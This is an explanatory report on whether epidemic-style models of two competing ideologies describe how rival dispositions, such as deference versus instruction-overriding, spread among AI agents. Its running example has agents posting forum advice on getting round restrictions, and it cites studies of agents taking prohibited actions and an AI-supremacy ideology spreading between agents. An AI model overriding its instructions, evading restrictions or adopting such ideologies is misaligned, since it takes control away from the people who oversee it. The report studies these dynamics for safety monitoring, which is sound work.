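# Do contagion models of two competing ideologies describe how rival values and norms spread among AI systems?

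## The question and the two-ideology model

Epidemiologists model an outbreak by dividing people into those who can still catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered. Equations based on how fast people move between these groups give the size of each group over time. Over the past two decades, mathematicians have applied this method to votes for a small party, membership of an extremist movement and political ideologies in general, treating them as things that spread from person to person. Several of these models have two ideologies competing for one public. In these models, the starting numbers and a few rates determine whether one ideology drives out the other or both survive.

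Something similar could happen among AI systems. Companies run large numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and these agents increasingly read what other agents write. For example, agents might work on three platforms: a service for writing software, an online marketplace, and a forum where agents leave advice for one another. Some would defer strictly to their instructions, others would readily override an instruction that stood in the way of finishing a task, and most would have no settled tendency. If an agent that overrides instructions posted a note on the forum about how to get round a restriction, a few of the agents that read it might begin to act the same way. A post in favour of deference could have the opposite effect.

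This report asks whether the equations for two rival ideologies among citizens also describe the two rival tendencies among these agents. If they do, there is a rate of spread below which overriding dies out by itself, and a developer could predict which tendency would prevail by measuring a few rates. If they don't, that developer would be measuring the wrong quantities, for example by counting overriding agents on the forum when the tendency had arrived with last week's software update.

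Most such agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The weights normally stay fixed after that and are the same in every copy of the model. Two copies can still behave differently because each also works from a context, which is all the text it has at that moment, such as the conversation so far, the documents it has opened and its search results. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the product. A deployment is a model put to use with a particular system prompt, set of tools and memory. A session is one run of a deployment, starting with an empty context.

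A disposition, such as deference or overriding, is an AI system's stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Every copy of a system has the dispositions that come from its weights, but a disposition that comes from the context can be present in one copy and absent in another, a difference with no real counterpart among citizens.

### Compartments and the reproduction number

An epidemic model groups people into compartments by their state and treats everyone in a compartment as identical. The best-known such model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927 and, as *Sensitivity to model structure* recounts, came to be called SIR after its compartments: susceptible, infective (or infected) and recovered. Susceptible people catch the disease from infected people at a rate that depends on the number of each. Infected people recover at a steady rate and are then permanently immune.

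The course of the epidemic depends on two numbers. The first, β, is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The second, γ, is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Their ratio is the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, the average number of infections one case causes when nobody else has the disease.

Suppose an infected person infects one other person every two days (β = 0.5) and stays ill for four days (γ = 0.25). Then R0 is 2, so one case leads to two, two lead to four, and the outbreak grows. As more people catch the disease, fewer remain susceptible, and once half the population has been infected, each new case infects only one other person on average. From then on the number of cases falls, and the epidemic ends after reaching about 80 percent of the population. If β were 0.2 instead, R0 would be 0.8, and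 a handful of cases would die out without any intervention.

*Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating R0 as a property of the disease itself, because it also depends on behaviour and environment. The paper adds that researchers rarely measure R0 directly and that the values they estimate depend on the structure of the model. The warning applies at least as strongly to a disposition such as overriding, which might have an R0 above 1 on a forum where agents read each other's posts all day and far below 1 on a platform where they never meet.

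Permanent immunity is the wrong assumption for ideologies, because someone who leaves a party can rejoin it or join its rival. The SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) allows for this by returning people who recover to the susceptible compartment. The *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* gives the example of a computer that antivirus software cleans but does not keep protecting, so the same virus can infect it again. When R0 is above 1, an SIS infection persists and settles at the level where each case causes one new case on average, which is a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population. With an R0 of 2, the infected share stays at one half indefinitely.

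### Two countries, two blocs

*Cross-border political competition* (Segovia-Martin and Rivero, 2024) presents the two-ideology model. Segovia-Martin had set out the same equations two years earlier in a preprint, *Modelling the dynamics of cross-border ideological competition* (2022). In each of two countries, some citizens support one ideology, some support its rival and the rest support neither. Supporters of the same ideology in the two countries form a bloc, so opponents of a tax in one country, for example, have allies in the other.

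The model divides the home population into people who hold ideology A, people who hold ideology B and people who hold neither. The shares of the population in these three compartments are u, v and s, which add up to 1. People move between the compartments in several ways.

Adherents of A recruit uncommitted citizens at home. The recruitment rate β_A is how often adherents of A contact uncommitted people multiplied by how likely a contact is to persuade them. The flow of recruits is β_A·s·u, so it is large only when there are many recruiters and many people left to recruit. Segovia-Martin and Rivero explain that at β = 0.04 per year, it takes 25 party members to win over one uncommitted voter in a year.

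Foreign holders of A also recruit people in the home population. If they make up a share U of the foreign population and recruit at rate b_A, they add a flow of (1 − β_A)·b_A·s·U at home. The factor (1 − β_A) gives home recruiters the first chance and leaves foreign recruiters whoever remains. This is slightly odd, because β_A is a rate per year and would exceed 1 if the unit of time were long enough. The factor makes little difference when β_A is between 0 and 0.2 per year, as in the paper's simulations.

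Adherents of each ideology also convert adherents of the other without an uncommitted phase in between. These flows depend on how many people are on each side, and foreigners again add to the pressure. Each year, a fixed fraction γ of adherents lapses and rejoins the uncommitted. People die or emigrate at rate μ, and an equal number of new voters enters, all of them uncommitted. The simulations use a μ of 0.016, which corresponds to 62.5 years of political life, and a γ of 0.01.

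The model uses two countries to address the political question of whether a small gain in influence abroad can overturn the balance at home, and in the simulations it sometimes does. The two agent platforms in the opening example could stand in for the two countries. But the full mechanism of competition is also present within a single population, where the equations are short enough to read.

### The one-population version

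Without the foreign terms, the model reduces to two equations:

u′ = β_A·s·u − δ·u − φ·u·v

v′ = β_B·s·v − δ·v + φ·u·v

Here u′ and v′ are the rates at which the two shares change, and s is the uncommitted share, 1 − u − v. In each line the first term is recruitment from the uncommitted and the second is exit. The exit rate δ is the sum of the lapse and death rates (δ = γ + μ). Lapse and death have the same effect in this model because a lapsed adherent becomes uncommitted and a dead one is replaced by an uncommitted newcomer. The third term is direct conversion, which has opposite signs in the two lines because whatever B gains by conversion, A loses. The net conversion rate φ is the rate at which B converts A's members minus the rate at which A converts B's, so a positive φ favours B.

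In an example population, 30 percent hold A, 10 percent hold B and 60 percent hold neither. Both sides recruit at 0.05 per year, δ is 0.026 and φ is 0.02. Over a year, A recruits 0.9 percent of the population, loses 0.78 percent through lapse or death and loses another 0.06 percent to B, for a net gain of 0.06 percentage points. B recruits 0.3 percent of the population and loses 0.26 percent, but converts from A raise its net gain to 0.10 points. Relative to its size, B grows five times as fast as A.

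People who leave either ideology can be recruited again immediately, so the model is related to an SIS model with two competing infections and has no immune compartment like the one in SIR. Without B, A would have an R0 of β_A/δ, which is about 1.9 at the rates just given, and would settle at 48 percent of the population.

Reducing the model to one population also avoids a problem in the two-country version. Segovia-Martin and Rivero simplify their system by combining two cross-border conversion flows into a single net term. One flow depends on A's share at home multiplied by B's share abroad, and the other on B's share at home multiplied by A's share abroad, so subtracting one rate from the other is exact only when the two products are equal. Within one population, both flows depend on u·v, so the subtraction is always exact.

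Except for the lapse term, these equations come from Misra (2012), *A simple mathematical model for the spread of two political parties*. Misra took the epidemic approach from a model of American third parties. Romero, Kribs-Zaleta and colleagues (2009) published a later version of that model in *An Epidemiological Approach to the Spread of Political Third Parties*. Their model follows a single party, whose supporters are either ordinary voters or members, meaning activists. Both groups influence other voters, but members do so more strongly and never resign. They found that a large enough core of members can keep a party going even when each ordinary voter recruits fewer than one other.

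Misra replaced the single party with two symmetrical ones and asked when both survive. In the worked example, party B recruits from the uncommitted at 1/24 per year and party C at only 1/36, but C wins more members from B than it loses to B. The system settles with 20 percent of people in B and 30 percent in C. Misra concluded that keeping existing members matters more to a party than finding new ones. The example shows that a party that recruits better can still end up smaller. But it is weak evidence that retention generally matters more than recruitment, because Misra had no data on movement between parties and chose the rates so that both parties would survive. A later paper, *Modelling the dynamics of two political parties in the presence of switching* (2016), replaces Misra's constant net rate with functions that describe how people switch.

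In *A Bare-Bones Mathematical Model of Radicalization*, McCluskey and Santoprete (2017) studied whether governments could weaken an extremist ideology by supporting a moderate one. They proved that if people never move directly from one ideology to the other, the ideology with the larger R0 eliminates its rival, even if the rival would have spread on its own. The one-population equations show why. Suppose A recruits at a rate of 0.05 a year and B at 0.04, and people leave each at 0.026. By itself, B has an R0 of about 1.5. But once A is established, it reduces the uncommitted share to 52 percent, and at that level 100 adherents of B recruit only about 2.1 people a year while losing 2.6, so B dies out. When McCluskey and Santoprete added conversion in one direction, the two ideologies could coexist, and sometimes the one with the smaller R0 won. They concluded that a moderate movement may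 serve as a path into the extreme one if its members later convert.

### What the model takes for granted

Segovia-Martin and Rivero state most of their assumptions explicitly. The ideologies don't change as they pass from person to person, and no one can hold both at once or hold one only partly. Mixing within each country is homogeneous, meaning that every person is equally likely to meet every other. The population stays constant because arrivals balance departures.

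The model also assumes that recruitment is proportional to s·u, so an uncommitted person who meets twice as many adherents is twice as likely to join in a given short period. The first adherent someone meets has as much effect as the tenth, and adherents do not suddenly become more persuasive once they are a majority. This is reasonable for a virus, where one exposure can be enough, but for a norm it is a substantive claim about psychology, or about whatever takes the place of psychology in a language model.

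Nothing enters the model from outside, either. People adopt a doctrine only through contact with its existing adherents, so a doctrine with no adherents never gains any. *A model of ideological struggle* (Vitanov, Dimitrova and Ausloos, 2009) lets the population grow and distinguishes conversion through personal contact from conversion through newspapers, television and other mass communication. Mass communication can convert people who have had no contact with a believer, and in this model it can sustain an ideology by itself. Romero and colleagues also included the media, but only as an influence drawing voters away from the third party.

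Each of these choices looks different when the members are AI agents. The model assumes that newcomers to the electorate are uncommitted, but a new deployment already has the disposition its developer trained into it. Agents meet through the platforms that connect them, so they do not mix uniformly. A developer who changes the weights reaches every copy at once, which is closer to a broadcast than to a conversation. Only evidence about AI systems can settle whether such differences just change the values of the rates or require different equations.

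### The fit to American elections

Segovia-Martin and Rivero also compared their model with data, which few papers of this type do. They used the 23 US presidential elections from 1932 to 2020, treating Democratic voters as one ideology, Republican voters as the other, and eligible nonvoters as the uncommitted. They added random noise to recruitment, let the population grow, and averaged 10,000 simulated histories. The result follows the record fairly closely, with an average error between 13 and 15 percent for each of the three groups, and accounts for about 80 percent of the variance. A baseline that always predicts the historical average had errors of 35 to 44 percent.

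With plausible rates, the equations can produce curves of about the right shape. This is a minimum requirement for the model, but only weak evidence that contagion produced the curves. The electorate grew a great deal between 1932 and 2020, all three groups grew with it, and the model takes population growth as an input. Almost any rising line would fit such data better than a flat average, so a simple trend would have been a fairer comparison. The validation also compares one simulated history with the record in five overlapping windows, and the paper does not describe fitting the model to some elections and testing it on others.

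Competition between the parties, the part of the model that matters for two competing dispositions, hardly affects the fit. The validated version gives both parties the same recruitment rate, 0.0825 per year, and the same power to convert each other's supporters, so direct conversion between the two at home cancels out exactly. With equal rates, the party that starts ahead stays ahead, apart from random noise. The Democrats started ahead in 1932, with 22.8 million votes to 15.8 million, but by the paper's count the Republicans have won the popular vote eight times since. A model of competition should help explain those eight wins, but this version does not.

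The authors had no data for the foreign half of the model. They assumed 500 million people outside the United States, roughly the population of Europe in 1932, and divided them equally among pro-Democrats, pro-Republicans and neither. In the best fit, American parties have 8.25 times as much influence per head as their allies abroad. The paper's finding that foreign influence can decide an American election therefore comes from the model's equations, without any measurement of foreign influence.

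Romero and colleagues fitted their model to Green Party registrations in six states and the District of Columbia over about a decade. In California, New York, Oregon and the District, registrations had been growing but began to fall after the November 2004 election. A single set of rates could not fit both periods, so the researchers estimated new rates for the later years. The estimated rate at which the major parties and the media drew Green voters away was orders of magnitude higher in that period. They explain this by voters paying much more attention to the two main parties, which may well be right. But the model did not predict the decline, and it could match the later data only because they let its rates change when political conditions changed.

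## Two ways a minority can displace a majority

Suppose that one agent in ten on the forum overrides its instructions, and that the share is growing. Overriding may spread at a better rate than deference, in which case it would have grown even from one agent in a thousand. Or the overriding agents may have become numerous enough to convert the others, in which case a smaller group would have failed to grow. A developer who resets half of the overriding agents only delays the spread in the first case, but may stop it in the second by reducing the group below the size it needs.

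### Winning on rates

In the one-population model, dividing each equation by its own share gives the growth rate of each ideology. When adherents of both leave at the same rate δ, subtracting A's growth rate from B's gives

d/dt ln(v/u) = (β_B − β_A)·s + φ·(u + v)

The left side is the proportional growth rate of v/u, the ratio of B's adherents to A's. The exit terms cancel, leaving B's advantage in recruitment and its advantage in conversion. As the number of uncommitted people grows, the recruitment advantage counts for more and the conversion advantage for less.

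If both ideologies recruit equally well, the recruitment term is zero and the conversion term is positive for any φ above zero. B then always gains on A, whatever their shares, and eventually eliminates it. B needs no minimum size in these equations, but they ignore chance, which could still eliminate B in a real population if it had only a handful of adherents.

The takeover can be very slow. If both sides recruit at 0.12 a year, with an exit rate of 0.026 and a φ of 0.01, the two ideologies together settle at 78 percent of the population (1 − 0.026/0.12). The ratio v/u then grows by 0.01 × 0.78, or about 0.78 percent a year. If B starts with 10 percent of all adherents, the ratio starts at 1/9, and B needs about 280 years to draw level with A and another 280 to reach 90 percent. Starting from 1 percent, B would draw level after almost 590 years. Returning half of B's members to the uncommitted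 at the outset would delay B by less than 90 years. For AI agents the same rates might apply per day or per hour, in which case these times would be in days or hours instead of years.

When one side recruits better and the other converts better, both can survive. In the earlier example, A recruited at 0.05 and B at 0.04, people left both at 0.026, and B died out because nobody converted. If we add conversion in B's favour at rate φ, A still eliminates B when φ is below about 0.011, and B eliminates A when φ is above about 0.019. Between these values the two coexist, because each grows when it is rare.

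McCluskey and Santoprete express such results with an invasion number, the average number of new adopters that one adherent produces when the rival ideology is already established. Without conversion, an ideology's invasion number is its reproduction number divided by its rival's. In the example, B's invasion number is 0.8, so B fails. Conversion towards B raises B's invasion number and lowers A's. If only one ideology has an invasion number above 1, it normally excludes the other, and if both do, they coexist. Epidemiologists borrowed the idea from ecology, where the principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species competing for exactly the same resource cannot coexist. Here the resource is the pool of uncommitted people, and conversion allows coexistence because it gives one side a second source of members.

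### When the starting shares decide

If both invasion numbers are below 1, neither ideology can spread where the other is established. The system is then bistable, meaning that it has two stable outcomes and the starting shares determine which one it reaches. This never happens in the one-population model with equal exit rates. When φ is positive, B is the better converter. If B also recruits at least as well as A, it gains on A whatever their current shares, and wins. If A recruits better, B does best when few people are uncommitted. But A's better recruiting leaves few people uncommitted when A dominates, so its dominance creates conditions that suit B. Bistability would require each ideology to benefit from its own dominance.

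Unequal exit rates remove this obstacle, because they add a further term, −(δ_B − δ_A), to the growth rate of v/u. For example, A might recruit slowly and keep its members (β_A = 0.05, δ_A = 0.01), while B recruits quickly and loses members quickly (β_B = 0.20, δ_B = 0.10), with φ = 0.05. B then gains on A only when more than 40 percent of the population is uncommitted. When A is established, only 20 percent is uncommitted, so a small group of B's adherents shrinks by 2 percent a year. When B is established, its high turnover keeps half the population uncommitted, so a small group of A's adherents shrinks by 1 percent a year.

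Each ideology thus maintains the conditions in which it does better than its rival. The population can also balance with 40 percent holding A, 20 percent holding B and 40 percent holding neither, but this balance is unstable, and a small change sends the population towards one ideology or the other. McCluskey and Santoprete found the same pattern in their larger model, which separates recruiters from other adherents. At intermediate rates of conversion between the ideologies, neither could spread from small numbers once its rival was established.

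So a population can have a threshold even if nobody in it cares what the majority thinks. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *The SIS Competition Model for Conflicting Rumors*, reached the same conclusion with a different model. In their model, everyone supports one of two opinions and is either spreading a rumour in its favour or silent. A silent person who hears a rumour may start spreading it, switching sides if they supported the other opinion. Spreaders eventually lose interest and fall silent, but they keep their opinion.

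When people rarely switch camps, the larger camp gains an advantage that isn't written directly into the equations. Only spreaders recruit, and only silent supporters can be converted. The number of silent supporters in a camp settles at a level that depends on the rumour's reproduction number, not on the camp's size. A small camp is therefore mostly silent and easy to recruit from, and its silent fraction rises further as it loses members.

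Takiguchi and Nemoto derive a formula for the threshold. Suppose that A's rumour has a reproduction number of 4 among its own supporters and B's has 3, that spreaders of both lose interest equally fast, and that A is also twice as good at converting opponents. Their formula implies that A still loses if it starts with less than about 36 percent of the population. In one of their simulations, where the rates were closer together and B was the better converter, the threshold was 56.6 percent. A won when it started with 57 percent and lost when it started with 56 percent.

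The same model allows coexistence when, within each camp, the opposing rumour spreads more easily than the camp's own. People are then more willing to pass on a rumour that has just changed their minds than one that supports what they already thought. Takiguchi and Nemoto give the example of a correction that is dull to people who already know the truth but shocking to those who believe the fake news. This correction survives only while enough people still believe the fake news, so it can die out if it becomes more interesting to its own side. For one set of rates, the correction keeps circulating if its reproduction number among its own supporters is below 0.72, dies out between 0.72 and 1 because too few opponents remain, and survives again above 1. The model has no uncommitted compartment, so its numbers do not carry over to the two-ideology equations, but it shows that a rising share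 can weaken an idea as well as strengthen it.

### A change of rate mistaken for chaos

Segovia-Martin and Rivero present their simulation scenarios V and VI as a political "butterfly effect". As before, we can treat the blocs as supporters and opponents of a tax, each with a party at home and one abroad. Each country begins with a third of its people on each side and a third uncommitted. The anti-tax party recruits at 0.12 a year at home and 0.06 abroad, and the pro-tax party at 0.04 at home and 0.12 abroad. The scenarios differ only in φ_D, the rate at which the anti-tax party abroad converts its opponents, which is 0.02 in scenario V and 0.03 in scenario VI. In each scenario one bloc eliminates the other in both countries, and the paper reports that the winner changes at a φ_D of about 0.0267.

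Segovia-Martin and Rivero say this shows that the system is highly sensitive to initial conditions and suffers from "deterministic chaos". But the two scenarios start from identical shares, so they cannot show sensitivity to initial conditions. In a chaotic system, two histories with the same rates and almost the same starting point soon diverge completely and never settle down. Here the two scenarios have different rates, and both settle into a steady state.

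A stability calculation gives a simpler account. It takes a population in which one bloc has every adherent, adds a tiny group from the rival bloc, and asks whether that group grows. For the paper's full set of equations, the long-run growth rates of the tiny group per year (the leading eigenvalues, in mathematical terms) are:

| φ_D | Anti-tax group facing an established pro-tax bloc | Pro-tax group facing an established anti-tax bloc | Bloc that wins |
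|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (scenario V) | −0.0053 | +0.0058 | Pro-tax |
| 0.03 (scenario VI) | +0.0029 | −0.0026 | Anti-tax |

The pro-tax state stops being stable when φ_D reaches about 0.0264, and the anti-tax state becomes stable at about 0.0269. Between these values, either bloc grows when it is tiny, so the two should coexist. The two one-bloc states are never both stable at the same value of φ_D. This suggests that the rate φ_D determines which bloc wins, regardless of their starting shares. The calculation does not quite prove this, because it covers only conditions close to the two one-bloc states and could miss a stable mixture elsewhere.

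The paper's stability analysis instead concludes that both states are stable whatever the conversion rates, and that the initial conditions determine which one occurs. That analysis omits what a small rival group gains and loses through conversion, which is what changes between the two scenarios. The calculation above also avoids the merged cross-border flows in the paper's shortened equations.

The paper's text also appears to swap the results. It lists the anti-tax bloc as the winner of scenario V and the pro-tax bloc as the winner of scenario VI, which would mean that the anti-tax side lost because it became more persuasive. The full equations give the opposite, more natural result. They also put the winning pro-tax bloc at 83 percent of each country, while the paper reports 85.

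In these scenarios, then, the winning bloc wins because of its rates, and neither bloc started as a minority. Forecasting a winner from measured rates is risky near the changeover from one winner to the other, where an error of a few percent in one rate reverses the forecast. The mistake would also be hard to notice early, because the population changes so slowly there. In scenario VI, a tiny anti-tax group facing an established pro-tax bloc would need about 235 years to double.

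### Committed minorities

Most research on how large a minority must be to displace a majority uses a different kind of model, in which some members are committed agents that always promote the same option. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established majority.

Such a threshold exists only if people need more than one contact to change their minds. Commitment alone does not create one. Suppose A and B have equal rates in the one-population model and nobody converts directly, but a few of A's adherents never lapse. B's adherents can only just replace themselves by recruitment, while A recruits at the same rate and has a core that needs no replacing. B therefore slowly disappears, however small the core is.

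Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a model with this property. Each member holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At every step a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a randomly chosen listener, and a speaker who holds both picks one at random. If the listener already holds that opinion, both members keep only that one. If not, the listener adds it. At the start a committed share p holds A and everyone else holds B.

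A listener who holds B must usually hear A twice in a row to give B up. The first message leaves them holding both opinions. When few agents are committed to A, the next message is nearly always B, and the listener returns to the majority. As committed agents become more common, hearing A twice in a row becomes much more likely, and each convert who starts speaking for A increases that likelihood further.

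In a very large population, the critical mass is about 9.8 percent. Just below that threshold, 65 percent of the population still holds only B, and just above it B disappears. In a finite population, a lucky run of meetings can produce a takeover below the threshold, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount of time. Xie and colleagues gave the committed agents no extra persuasive power. These agents speak as often as the others and differ only in never changing their opinion.

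The threshold depends heavily on the rule for how people change their minds. It falls to 7.2 percent when only the listener updates after a conversation, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Influencing on Random Geometric Graphs* (2014). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a survey of such models, gives a range of 10 to 40 percent when people differ in how committed they are.

*Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (Wyse and Foxall, 2024) shows where the threshold comes from. In its model, each uncommitted person remembers the last M opinions they heard and voices whichever is more common among them. When M is 1, people repeat the last opinion they heard, and a committed minority of any size eventually wins. The result is the same when M is 2, because people who remember one of each opinion voice the two equally often.

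A memory of three is long enough to create a threshold. If a fraction r of everything people hear is A, the chance that at least two of someone's last three memories are A is 3r² − 2r³. For small r this is much less than r, so uncommitted people voice A more rarely than they hear it. With a committed share C, the fraction of talk in favour of A settles where

r = C + (1 − C)·(3r² − 2r³)

The equation always has the solution r = 1, in which everyone voices A. When C is 5 percent, it has two more. One, at r = 0.06, is stable and leaves the old convention almost intact. The other, at r = 0.44, is unstable, and the committed group would have to push the population past it to establish A. As C rises, these two solutions move closer together, until they meet at r = 0.25 and vanish when C = 1/9, or about 11 percent. Above that threshold, r = 1 is the only solution left, and the population moves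 to A. A longer memory makes each chance encounter matter less, which raises the threshold to 31 percent for a memory of 25 and towards 50 percent as memory grows without limit.

| How an uncommitted person changes | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last opinion heard (memory of one) | None; any committed share wins |
| Can hold both opinions; only the listener updates | 7.2% |
| Can hold both opinions; speaker and listener update | 9.8% |
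| Voices the majority of the last 3 opinions heard | 11.1% |
| Voices the majority of the last 25 opinions heard | 31% |
| Voices the majority of a very long memory | Approaches 50% |

In these models, a critical mass appears when the response to other people's opinions is S-shaped, weak at first and then steep. Its size varies between models because it depends on the exact shape of that response. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of memory length in this model would be the number of earlier exchanges still in its context, which a developer can change with a setting.

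*Coupling opinion dynamics and epidemiology* (Goetz, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) models a population with no committed agents, where changing one person's opinion takes q people who hold the opposite one. If both opinions are equally attractive, a minority can never win under this rule. When q is 1, switches in the two directions cancel and each opinion keeps its share. When q is more than 1, whichever opinion starts above 50 percent takes over the whole population.

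Real majorities may have committed members too. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) adds a second committed group to the two-opinion model. Neither opinion can then disappear, because each keeps its committed members. If both committed groups are small, the population has two stable states, one dominated by A and one by B, and its history determines which one it is in. To overturn B's majority, A's committed group must be large enough to eliminate the state in which B dominates. That takes about 10 percent of the population if B has no committed members, and about 16 percent if B's committed group is equally large. If the two groups are equal and each exceeds 16.2 percent, the only stable state is one in which neither opinion dominates.

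### The threshold in human groups

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 participants had a financial incentive to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on one, confederates of the researchers tried to change it. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2018), the share of confederates varied between groups, and any member of a group could interact with any other, which matches the homogeneous mixing of the models.

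Minorities consistently overturned the norm once they reached a critical mass of about 25 percent, the figure given in the researchers' own summary, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* (Atlas of Science). That is well below the 51 percent that standard economic theory would predict, according to the summary, and well above the 10 percent in the best-known model.

This is good evidence of a critical mass because the experiment varied the size of the minority. A record of one minority growing from 10 to 60 percent would fit either a critical mass or a norm that spread at a better rate. If the confederates had won because of a better rate, small groups would have succeeded too, only more slowly. In an experiment of limited length, a slow success could in principle look like a failure, but a sharp change in outcome at a particular size is hard to explain by rates alone.

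The 25 percent figure is less certain than the existence of a threshold. It comes from ten groups whose members had little reason to prefer one norm to the other as long as they agreed. People who believed in the old norm, or benefited from it, would presumably hold out longer, as committed members of the majority do in Xie and colleagues' model. Wyse and Foxall's rule gives a threshold of about 24 percent when agents remember 11 or 12 opinions, so a model of this kind can reproduce the human result. But the rule gives 11 percent when they remember three, and there is no reason to expect the human number in a population whose members remember and respond differently. The critical mass for AI agents therefore has to be measured in AI populations.

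## What counts as a member of an AI population, and as its values

A compartment model needs countable members and states that exclude each other. Citizens are easy to count, and Segovia-Martin assumes that each supports only one ideology at a time. AI systems may fail either requirement.

### Four things to count

A researcher could define the members of an AI population as sets of weights, deployments, sessions, or agents that keep memory files between sessions and read them when they start up.

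Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which part of a language model, if any, could be a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) find hardware a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between servers in different cities while each server handles many conversations at once. They also find the weights a poor candidate, because the same weights behave very differently in different conversations. Among the established candidates, they favour the model as it runs in a single conversation, which is close to a session.

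The units in a contagion model must be able to change state one at a time, but they don't need minds. The right unit therefore depends on where the disposition is stored.

| Unit | Where the disposition sits | What one change affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | The weights | Every copy of the model | Until the developer retrains or retires the model |
| Deployment | The system prompt and tools | Every session of that product | Until the operator edits them |
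| Agent with lasting memory | The files it reads on starting up | That agent's later sessions | Until something rewrites or deletes the files |
| Session | The rest of the context | That session | Until the session ends |

Experiments have found dispositions at several of these levels. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an epidemic account in which each session is a member of the population. The researchers ran four models as agents in 20 scenarios. The agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 percent of runs on normal tasks, and in 40 to 95 percent of runs that started partway through a task that was already going wrong. If the weights were the member instead, each model would belong in two compartments at once. However, the researchers wrote the bad start into the agent's own history, and a message from another agent might have less effect.

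For other dispositions, the deployment is the natural unit to count. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put 21 models into ordinary working situations with no malicious requests. The assigned persona strongly affected how often a model acted against human values, while the settings that control randomness in its output had little effect. An operator who puts such a persona in a system prompt gives it to every session of the product.

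Agents with lasting memory are the most like citizens, because each has its own history. In one experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents exchange messages and then lose their whole context, so an idea persists only if an agent has written it into its files.

A developer who sees an agent overriding its instructions can find where that disposition is stored by starting a new session, then clearing the agent's files, then removing the system prompt. If the agent still overrides its instructions after all three steps, the disposition is in the weights.

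### A million members or three

Suppose that three models run a million sessions between them: 600,000 on the largest, 300,000 on the next and 100,000 on the smallest. If overriding is stored in the context, each session counts as a member, so the population has a million members. If each member has an independent 10 percent chance of adopting it this week, the share that adopts will almost certainly fall between 9.9 and 10.1 percent. An equation for the average share will therefore closely match the actual share.

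If overriding is stored in the weights, the population has three members, one for each model. If each model has a 10 percent chance of acquiring it in this week's update, the expected share is still 10 percent, but the actual share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, so a smooth curve through the average describes none of the possible outcomes. There is a 73 percent chance that no model changes, a 24 percent chance that one does and a 3 percent chance that two or three do.

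The share that overrides also depends on whether we count models or sessions. If only the smallest of the three models overrides, the share is a third of the models but a tenth of the sessions. If an update then makes the middle model override too, the share of sessions jumps from 10 to 40 percent overnight. Anyone who estimated a recruitment rate from the session counts would wrongly infer rapid contagion, although no session had influenced another.

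In a mixed case, the disposition is in the context, but the weights determine which agents are susceptible. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that an ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, while agents running on others, such as GPT-5.4, were immune. Suppose a forum post persuades all 100,000 sessions of the smallest model and no others, which is 10 percent of its readers. A contagion model that gave every session a 10 percent chance of being persuaded per reading would predict that repeated exposure eventually persuades nearly every session, but the real spread would stop at 100,000. Giving each AI model its own recruitment rate solves this problem but requires measuring more rates.

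### Convention, belief, persona and value

Counting adherents also requires a rule for deciding which agents qualify. "Ideology" covers several things that an agent can hold separately, and each needs a different test.

An agent follows a convention because others do. If the agents on the forum begin their posts with a certain tag, a newcomer that copies the tag has adopted a convention, and it will probably drop the tag once the others do. The experiment by Centola and colleagues, which found a critical mass of about 25 percent, tested a convention of this kind.

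A belief is a claim that the agent treats as true. For example, an agent might believe that a restriction is a software fault. It should then rely on that claim when planning its work, even if nobody asks about it, and drop the claim when shown good evidence that the restriction is deliberate.

A persona is a bundle of dispositions presented as one character, so the test for a persona is whether those dispositions change together. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. They cite work in which a helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model stopped refusing them when researchers induced the character more deeply. An agent on the forum could likewise talk like a rebel and still obey every instruction.

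We can tell that an agent holds a value by what it gives up for it. An agent that values deference, for example, stops at a restriction even when stopping means failing the task and most of the agents around it carry on. Knowing what a value requires is not enough. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked four models to pick the action that best fitted a given value, and the models chose correctly 89 percent of the time. This shows that the models understand the values, but an agent that doesn't value tradition could still pick the action that best fits it.

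The opening example concerns a value in this sense, namely whether finishing the task or following the instruction takes priority when the two conflict. A threshold measured on conventions may not apply to it, because an agent that changes its tag to match the majority coordinates more easily and loses nothing, whereas starting to override instructions goes against its training.

### Answers, files and actions

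Researchers have measured these states mainly by asking the model questions, reading what an agent writes in its files, or watching what it does. These methods often give different results.

Huang and colleagues gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and tradition. They then had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit, with each action representing one value. The correlation between the values the models professed and those they chose was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For 47 human participants it was 0.41, so people show a gap too. Choosing an action from a list is still answering a question, and the gap between a model's answers and what it does as an agent with real tools could be wider.

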